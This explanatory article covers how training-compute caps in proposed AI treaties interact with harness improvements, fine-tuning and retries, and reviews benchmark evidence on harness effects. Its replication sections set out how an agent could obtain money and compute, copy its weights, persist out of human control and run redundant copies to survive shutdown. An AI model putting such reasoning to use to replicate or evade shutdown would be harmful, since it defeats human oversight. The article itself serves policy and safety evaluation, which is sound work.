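# Scaffolding, fine-tuning and autonomous replication under a training-compute cap

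## What is a training-compute cap, and what counts as autonomous replication?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on such a cap to keep developers from building systems that could escape human control. Such a system might be capable of autonomous replication, which means obtaining money or computers, using them to run copies of itself, and keeping the copies running without human help. A cap limits how a model is made, but people can make the finished model more capable by giving it better tools, training it a little further, or letting it compute for longer on each task. These changes may fall partly or wholly outside the cap.

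### Weights, training and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement called an architecture. Training sets the weights by running data through the model, measuring how far the output is from a target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

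Developers train large language models in stages. Pre-training comes first, uses general data such as text from the web, and is usually by far the largest stage. Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller, specially chosen data set, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards outputs that get a high score. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. Developers therefore have some freedom over where one stage ends and the next begins, which is a problem for a law that treats the stages differently.

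Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to set a model's weights. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand of these chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^23. Heim and Koessler also report that the training compute of large models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

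### Why the limit falls on training compute

Existing law already uses training compute to trigger duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A cap is stricter because it bans all training above a threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting work on superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty that includes a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

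Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then it is too late to prevent a dangerous one. Training compute, however, can be estimated before training starts from the number of chips a developer plans to use, their speed and how long they will run. The draft therefore requires developers to file an estimate in advance for all but small runs, so that inspectors can refuse to allow a run.

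The other reason is that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of enforcement proposals, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that only three firms supply the fast memory they need. Governments could therefore follow new chips from the factory into monitored buildings. Under the MIRI draft, the largest cluster that could stay outside monitoring is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Anyone trying to break the cap much faster would need many more chips, and inspectors have a chance of finding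 a large collection. A lower cap reduces that chance, because breaking it takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail, since a small facility looks like any other building.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call it an imperfect proxy and would use it only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's abilities. MIRI also concedes the point, and lists the uncertain effect of compute spent on post-training or inference as one limit of its own thresholds.

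### Autonomous replication

The standard definition comes from a 2023 report by the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose team later became the independent tester METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this capability, on their definition, to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

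- make money, whether by legitimate work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The words "to the extent that" make this a matter of degree. An agent that copies files onto a server a tester rented for it has done part of the third item, but it hasn't shown that it can pay to keep the server running.

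Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require the system to break out of its developer's control or extract its own weights, because they wanted a definition that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. The same reasoning covers open-weight models, which have no need to escape because anyone can download, run and modify their weights.

They also say replication deserves attention ahead of other skills, because copies outside human control could spend their resources on making more copies, fine-tuning themselves and writing better software to run inside. An estimate of what the system can do would then have to cover years of running time and perhaps millions of copies. This matters for a cap because the model could take over from its developers the work of improving it after training.

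The UK government's AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests, divides the capability differently. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. They arrived at four:

- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies;
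- obtaining the model's weights from wherever the developer keeps them;
- replicating onto compute, meaning setting up a working copy on a new machine;
- persistence, meaning keeping access to that machine, and staying out of human control, for an extended period.

RepliBench adds weight extraction to the 2023 definition and lists persistence separately, but it no longer treats self-improvement and the ability to change strategy as separate items. Downloading an open-weight model satisfies the extraction condition, leaving three others. Extraction may be the hardest of the four if the developer guards the weights closely.

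RepliBench tests the parts of autonomous replication one at a time, never the whole sequence. Failing a necessary part is good evidence that a model cannot replicate, but a model that passes every part may still fail to combine them, and the Institute does not claim that it would succeed. None of the seven models in the first round could do every part.

### Model, harness and agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To open a file or rent a server, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and memory, and controls when it retries or stops. An agent is the model and its harness together. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents* describes the basic cycle. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action. The harness carries out that action, for example by running a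 command, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the task is done or the run is stuck.

Anthropic's model Claude shows the difference a harness makes. An ordinary chat window is a thin harness. If a person asks Claude there to fix a small program that crashes, Claude suggests a correction as text, and the person has to paste it in, run the program, and come back with the next error message. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can use the same weights in a different harness. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." In Claude Code, the model can open the file, change it, run the program, read the error and try again.

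The harness can change a model's score substantially. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Any published score for a model on a multi-step task therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes explicit.

"Scaffold" is the older word for a harness, and most writers use the two interchangeably, but some distinguish them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from, and "harness" for the machinery that runs the loop. Here "harness" covers both.

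### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes rewriting instructions, fixing faulty tools, allowing more attempts and, where the tester has access, fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the best the model could have reached with more elicitation.

Nobody can measure that gap directly, because the best possible performance is unknown. Testers can return to an old model with better methods and see how much higher it scores, but the new score is still only a lower limit. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents were far from replicating, but wrote that their tests "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because other people could build stronger agents on the same one. They advised anyone assessing a planned training run to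 consider the most powerful agent that might later result from it. A cap requires the same kind of forecast for every model below it.

### Three things that "a fixed model" can mean

Arguments about whether a capped model can keep improving often stall because "the same model" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one does not apply to the others.

Developers can keep the *same weights* and give the model a new harness, better instructions, more memory, more tools or more inference compute (the computation used to run it). The two Claude products above differ in this way. No training takes place, so there are no training FLOP to count.

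Fine-tuning trains an existing pre-trained model further, without repeating pre-training. Kinniment and colleagues used the same harness to test an early version of GPT-4 and the version OpenAI released after fine-tuning it to be more helpful and less harmful. The released version completed three more of the twelve tasks. This is weak evidence because each agent attempted each task only once, but it is suggestive because OpenAI's fine-tuning was not aimed at replication. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

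Developers can train a more capable new model with the same number of FLOP by using better algorithms and cleaner data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks this trend. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that recent data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

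A law could stop one of these kinds of change without affecting the others. Limits on further training would not stop anyone from building a better harness, and a freeze on algorithm research would not stop a hobbyist from fine-tuning an existing open-weight model.

The word "post-training" adds to the confusion. In the MIRI draft, it means a training run that takes place after pre-training, and a training run by definition changes the model's parameters. The draft explicitly excludes methods that don't, such as prompting, from its list of methods used to create frontier models. Researchers often use a similar phrase far more broadly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, count five kinds of "post-training enhancement": tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better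 data for fine-tuning. Much of that list leaves the weights unchanged. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "post-training" for techniques that include letting a model use more computing power, which in treaty terms is inference. So a finding that "post-training" multiplied a model's performance may concern changes that a treaty's post-training limit would not cover.

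Davidson and colleagues also introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the unit used in much of the later debate. If an improvement makes a model trained with C FLOP perform as well as an unimproved model trained with C′ FLOP, the gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on the test used as much as five times the training compute would have.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a dispute among drafters over whether a threshold should count only pre-training compute or also the compute used to enhance the model later and to run it. Under either rule, the threshold depends on a prediction about what models trained below it could do. MIRI calls its own figure a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available at the time. Autonomous replication is plausibly much easier to achieve than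 superintelligence. A cap guards against it only if models trained under the limit can't replicate, and the evidence for that can only come from the agents and harnesses that exist when the parties sign. That evidence may no longer hold if the same models improve later.

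## How can an agent become more capable after its model is trained?

Most ways of improving an agent change what information the model receives, what actions its output can trigger, or how many attempts it gets. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. All of these methods help most on long tasks, where making each step slightly more reliable greatly improves the result.

### Tools and the loop around them

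A tool is a program that the harness runs when the model's output calls for it, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command line. A new tool lets the agent do and find out more, but it doesn't improve the model's skill at choosing among its options. If the model has already learned to call tools, the harness only has to describe the new one in the text it sends the model. Otherwise the model may need fine-tuning first. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. More tools aren't always better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which the web company Vercel improved an agent by cutting its tools from fifteen to two, perhaps because that left fewer ways to choose badly.

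The simplest harness carries out whatever action the model names and returns the result. A fuller one adds planning before the action and checking after it. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office and software work, gives the example of updating a business report, with its workbook and slides, when new data arrive. The agent has to find out which figures the data affect, choose a calculation, and order the work so that the numbers are updated before the charts. It then makes the edits and checks them by running the calculations, comparing claims with their sources and looking at the finished slides. It fixes a wrong formula locally but makes a new plan if the data change again. The model is the same throughout, and the gain comes from catching errors before later steps build on them.

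Checking depends on good records. Xu and colleagues distinguish an action the agent has attempted from one the software has accepted, one that has taken effect, and one whose effect the agent has confirmed against the task. An agent that mixes these up may repeat an action that already worked, which does no harm when saving a file but does when sending a message.

Recovery from errors seems to depend on the model as well as the harness. Zhang and colleagues call it a property of the harness, because the model gets no feedback except what the harness passes back. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs of a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had just failed. A harness that returns error messages can therefore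 help one model more than another.

### Context, summaries and notes

At each call the model works from its context, the text that the harness sends it, and it keeps nothing from earlier calls except what the harness puts back in. A long run soon produces more text than the context can hold or the model can use well, so the harness has to leave something out. It can drop the oldest material, replace it with a summary, or save it to a file and fetch it when needed. InfiAgent, one of the systems in the survey by Xu and colleagues, keeps its plans and intermediate results in a folder. It builds the context for each step from a snapshot of that folder and the latest few actions. An interrupted run can resume from the folder.

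Shortening the context can also reduce performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks, such as keeping several account balances correct through a series of operations. The models saw either the full history or a shortened one plus a carried-over record of the current state. With the shortened history, success fell faster as the number of steps grew. This suggests that a summary can lose information a later step needs, but it is weak evidence about summaries in general, because Mittal tried only one way of shortening and most of the models were small or old (GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were among them).

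The saved material can also outlast the run. After a task, the agent or a person writes down what worked, and the harness gives those notes to the next run. Notes can also be organized into a skill file, a written procedure for one kind of job that the harness loads when such a job comes up. In a method called Reflexion, the model writes a comment on a failed attempt and the harness supplies that comment on the next try. None of this changes the weights, so a copy of the model started without the notes doesn't benefit from them. But the notes are easy to copy to any number of agents, including agents built on a different model. Researchers have also tried inherited notes in replication tests.

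Adding memory to an agent does not always make it more capable. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours, both in a plain harness and in one with a simple memory added. On the long tasks, the memory helped none of the models and made some of them perform worse. A well-written skill file, which holds only what the job requires, may do better, but the experiment did not test one.

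### Several agents and several attempts

A harness can run many agents at once, usually with the same model weights, and give each its own context and part of the job. Dividing the work saves time, keeps each context short, and lets one agent check another's work. But agents can lose information each time they hand work to one another.

Longer jobs seem easier to divide among agents. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, points out that an hour of debugging hardly divides, because each action depends on the result of the last. A month-long software project divides fairly well, and human teams already work that way. If agents could reliably do pieces of about 80 hours, "manager" agents might hand them out and keep a project of any size moving. The author doubts that this would fully work, because cutting a six-month project into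 parts so cleanly that no worker needs the overall picture might itself be a two-month task.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of task division on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves, and one wrong move spoils it. Their system used separate model calls for each move and supplied only the information that move required. It sampled answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes, and it discarded answers whose form suggested they were unreliable. It finished without an error, using relatively small models.

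The arithmetic of the vote explains why. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it. If the harness waits for a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives about 99%. But the method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. At p = 0.4, a lead of three votes picks the wrong answer 77% of the time, so voting makes a common mistake more likely. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the task into steps themselves, which is easy for a puzzle but a large part of the problem in most real work.

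Another method is to let the agent attempt the whole task several times and keep the best result. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 0.1, ten attempts raise the chance to 65%. A person or program still has to pick out a successful attempt. If they do so correctly 88% of the time when one exists, the agent's overall success rate cannot exceed 88%, however many attempts it makes.

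Davidson and colleagues describe a version for mathematics problems in which a verifier, a model trained to rate solutions, scored 100 candidates and submitted the highest-scoring one. Running it cost about 200 times as much as asking once. Agents can be poor judges of their own attempts. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found agents submitting a worse solution than one they had already reached. Choosing the best attempt is much easier when a program can test each result.

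### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally preserves the model's size and architecture and most of what it learned in pre-training. It can teach the model to use a tool, follow an output format or work by the conventions of a particular field, without taking up room in the context window. It requires access to the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service.

Good examples for fine-tuning are often hard to get. In one method that Davidson and colleagues review, a model writes programming puzzles with solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the developers fine-tune the model on those that pass. An agent's successful runs in a good harness can also serve as training examples. This works because an automatic check separates right from wrong. Without one, the developer has to pay people to judge the examples or train on data that contain the model's own mistakes. Developers have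 to measure how much capability fine-tuning adds in practice.

### Why long tasks reward small improvements

Suppose a task has r steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it succeeds at each step with probability q, regardless of what happened before. It then completes the task with probability q^r. For q = 0.9 and r = 20, that is about 12%.

By the same formula, a small improvement in q can produce a large gain on a long task. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the success rate on a one-step task from 90% to 95%, a difference that a small test might not detect. On the twenty-step task, the success rate rises from 12% to 36%.

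If the agent can retry each step once, always notices a failure, and has an independent chance of success on the second try, a step fails only when both tries fail. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. With n tries at each step, the task succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − q)^n]^r, a formula *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives for agents with retries.

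These retries raise the number of tries from 20 to only about 22. If the agent instead restarted the whole task after each failure, with a 12% chance of success per attempt, it would need about thirteen complete attempts, or up to 260 steps, for an 81% chance that one of them worked. It would also have to identify which one. Most of the value of a checking loop comes from retrying single steps instead of the whole task.

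The calculation depends heavily on the agent noticing its failures. If it notices only half of them, one retry raises q to just 0.945, and the whole task succeeds about 32% of the time. *Grounded Scaling* adds that time, money and the rate limits of online services also restrict retries, and that a fixed total budget leaves fewer tries for each step as the task gets longer.

Researchers still disagree about how closely real agents follow q^r. Much of the argument concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that an agent completes half the time. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted METR's data well. If the chance of failure is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Nine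 months later, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a more flexible curve showed the rate of failure falling with task length for every model.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the curve can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easier ones remain, so the average failure rate appears to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the runs suggested a rising rate, as if errors compounded. That result depends on assumptions the data cannot verify, and it could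 also mean that human time is an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

Mittal's experiment gives some direct evidence of compounding, though again mostly from older models. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to uncover each link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen. In long runs, the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. So q^r with a fixed q is a fair first approximation, but it may overestimate the chance of success for an agent that has already made an error without noticing.

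### Occasional and persistent failures

The 82% figure also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. That is about right for occasional failures, such as when the model mistypes a file name or a website doesn't load, and trying again usually fixes them. Trying again doesn't fix persistent failures, such as when the model lacks a fact or skill that the step requires, or a service refuses every request of that kind.

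Suppose each step has a 5% chance of being one the model can't do, however often it tries. The chance that a twenty-step task has no such step is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and retries can't raise the task's success rate above that. The table compares two agents that both succeed at 90% of steps on the first try. The first agent's failures are all occasional, while half of the second agent's are persistent.

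| Tries allowed at each step | Whole task, all failures occasional | Whole task, half the failures persistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 82% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 36% |
| Unlimited | nearly 100% | 36% |

A test that allows one try gives the two agents the same score, and averages hide the difference too. Zhao and Ren give the example of a model that always answers half the questions in a set correctly and always fails the other half. A second try leaves its average success rate at 50%, although the retry formula applied to that average predicts 75%.

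Persistent failure is common in METR's data, at least for whole tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs by 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on how long the task takes a person. A first failure is therefore a fairly strong sign that the next run will fail too.

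Inconsistent results were also common. Planned Obsolescence reports that of the 19 longest tasks in METR's collection, which take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved four reliably and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five. Retries, voting and picking the best attempt could help with the ten it sometimes solved, but would do little for the five it never did.

Whether a failure is persistent depends on the agent, though. A search tool or skill file can supply a fact the model lacks, and fine-tuning may build in a missing skill. Retries and votes deal with occasional failures, while persistent ones require the slower work of finding the right tool, note or training data. Retries alone therefore do not close the elicitation gap, and the 36% ceiling in the example applies to retries and is little guide to what other methods could achieve with the same weights.

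### What this predicts for replication

Autonomous replication is a long task made up of very different kinds of steps. Setting up software on a new machine suits a harness well because the program either runs or produces an error message, usually a useful one, and a failed try takes a few minutes. In other steps, a mistake can be final. A provider that closes an account may refuse to open another. A payment sent to the wrong place is usually gone, and if the agent isn't sure whether a payment went through, trying again may mean paying twice. Staying hidden suits a harness even less, since an agent that people have noticed may get no signal until they shut down its machine.

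Retries don't help with irreversible steps. Suppose that failures in the earlier twenty-step task are still only occasional, but five of the steps allow a single try. One retry on each of the other fifteen raises the chance of completing the task to about 51%, compared with 82% when every step allows a retry. Unlimited retries on those fifteen raise it to 59%, the chance of getting all five irreversible steps right the first time.

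Staying in operation makes this harder because the task never ends. An agent with a 1% chance each week of a loss it can't repair has a 59% chance of lasting a year.

Two things weaken this argument. First, a harness can improve an irreversible step before the agent takes it by comparing the actions that several runs propose, as the Towers of Hanoi system did for every move. This helps with slips, but not much with uncertainty about how a bank or a hosting company will respond, because all the runs lack the same information. Second, running several copies makes it more likely that at least one lasts. If five copies each have an independent 59% chance of lasting a year, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. But copies that share an account, a source of money or a recognisable pattern of behaviour could all fail together.

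Agents can also make irreversible errors in software work. In the neuroscience study, an agent running in Claude Code ended its own session by mistake in 2 of 27 trials, and nothing inside that session could retry. A separate program that restarts the agent from its saved notes would make this error recoverable. Writing one is ordinary engineering, whereas nobody has an equally simple way to reopen a closed bank account.

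The calculation therefore implies that a better harness should help most where errors are visible and reversible, which in replication means installing software and getting a copy to run. It should help least with keeping accounts, making payments and staying unnoticed. Consistent with this, METR's researchers observed in 2025 that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. But that observation is more about whether errors are visible than whether they are reversible, and newer models have since overtaken the ones observed.

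Testing the same model in weaker and stronger harnesses could show that the prediction is wrong. If a stronger harness raised scores on accounts and payments as much as on installing software, then either checks made in advance catch more of the serious errors than assumed here, or the tests let agents retry where a real bank or hosting company would not.

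## How much does a better harness add to an unchanged model?

Replacing a crude or badly fitted harness can double a model's score on a test. Swapping one good general-purpose harness for another usually changes it by less than five percentage points. Researchers who disagree about the size of the effect have often measured different kinds of change, though small samples and unequal conditions also contribute to the disagreement. Almost all the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules.

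### Comparisons with large gaps

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of 731 repairs to real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, and point out that the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in SEAL. They took these figures from the leaderboard of Morph, which sells coding tools. Different teams built the two harnesses, and the scores don't show which feature of Claude Code made the difference.

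*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) removed some of these differences by running many agents on the same infrastructure. It compared harnesses written for a single benchmark with a "generalist" harness that used the same tools and instructions on every benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software repairs, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of published research from its code. Some of the gaps were very large. On the software repairs, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised harness and 34% with the generalist one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

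Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 pairs of leaderboard entries that ran the same model in different harnesses. The median gap was 15.6 points, and the largest was 48, for OpenAI's o4-mini (6% against 54%). On the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in the CORE-Agent harness and 77.8% in Claude Code. Donahue treats CORE-Agent as a generic baseline, but Kapoor and colleagues list it as specialised for that benchmark. If they are right, Claude Code, a general coding product, beat a harness built for the benchmark by about 36 points.

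The gap was smaller for xAI's Grok 4. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 58.6% on the full SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, in the open-source harness SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness.

Scores also differ between harnesses outside coding. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require searching the web and reading files, with three attempts at each. One harness was a basic loop, and the other two separated planning from action. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the basic loop and 84% in the better of the other two. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

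### A controlled comparison

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) isolated the harness's effect better than most studies, because both versions of the agent used the same harness code and differed only in one package of settings. The main model was the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the plain version, the model saw the full history of its work, and the run ended when that history filled the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The improved version shortened old tool results as the window filled, told the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failing command, and corrected a few predictable command errors.

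Lewis ran both versions on the same 169 software repairs with three window sizes, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Context window | Solved in plain version | Solved in improved version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest context window, the model solved two-thirds more tasks using the improved harness, but the harness made no difference with the largest window, which almost no run filled. SWE-bench Pro showed the same pattern. Out of 316 tasks, the model solved 31 with the plain harness and 72 with the improved one in a small window, compared with 101 and 99 in a large window. The better harness therefore recovered part of the performance lost to a small window and added nothing beyond that. Even with the improved harness, the model solved fewer tasks in a small window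 than it did with the plain harness in a large one.

The gain appeared in several models. With the same settings and the tight window, Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. But the improved version also did more work, reading about 81 million tokens on the 169 tasks against 38 million for the plain version, whose runs often stopped early. Lewis ran each task only once per version, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the results vary from run to run.

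### Comparisons with small gaps

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, such as building software and fixing bugs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose, 50% in OpenCode and 50% in OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46% in the same harnesses. The largest gap, eight points, had a 95% confidence interval of zero to 18 points.

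The harnesses differed far more in token use than in success. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions and written procedures, which probably narrowed the differences in success, because instructions usually account for much of the difference between harnesses.

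The strongest evidence for a small effect comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), because it also measured how much results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line, and repeated many of the combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best for all seven models.

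Liu and Han put tighter limits on the effect by testing four models on a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons, they ruled out a gap of more than five points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of the tasks in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode.

They did find real effects for particular pairings of harness and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, apparently in part because it stopped when a response hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

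*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three open-weight models each ran in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%.

### Why the results differ

Most of the large gaps between harnesses appear when one of them is weak. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three harnesses on 100 software repairs. Moving from a bare harness, with no retries, checks or shortening of the context, to a full one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. By their calculation, the harness accounted for nearly eight times as much variance as the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model accounted for nine times as much variance as the harness. These ratios depend heavily on which models and harnesses were compared, so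 neither applies to agents in general. Zhang and colleagues chose similar models and very different harnesses, whereas all three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were working systems.

A poor connection to the benchmark can also make a harness look weak. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Starace's basic loop had different tools from the other two harnesses, so both the tools and the loop may have contributed to its low score.

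The gain from a harness also depends on how well it fits the model. Developers increasingly train models on records of agents at work, and a model can become used to one harness's tools and formats. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another. But *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' own harnesses with a neutral one on private tasks and found no clear average advantage for either. With Claude Opus 4.8, the vendor's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks in existing software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. The second figure is uncertain because the sample is small, with a plausible range of about 3 to 45 points.

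Small samples can produce large gaps between harnesses by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by up to 27 points, but each combination had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each. If every task were a coin toss, four identical harnesses would on average show a gap of about 27 points between the best and the worst. Real tasks are more predictable, and the measured noise was closer to 13 points, but noise still makes the gap between the highest and lowest scores overstate the true difference. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time.

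Selection can also inflate the harness gains measured from leaderboards. For some of the benchmarks in his collection, Donahue paired each model's highest-scoring entry with its lowest, which favors large gaps. Leaks can inflate scores too. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one customer-service harness because its instructions included examples from the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts. A harness with a better search tool could score higher on such a test without making the agent better at repairing software.

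Harnesses also use different amounts of inference compute, so some of Lewis's gain may come from the extra tokens. But using more tokens doesn't reliably help. Vats and Golev cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness with 257 million input tokens and 57.8% in another with 3.9 million. Starace's basic loop made the most tool calls and, on the harder questions, recovered from errors least often.

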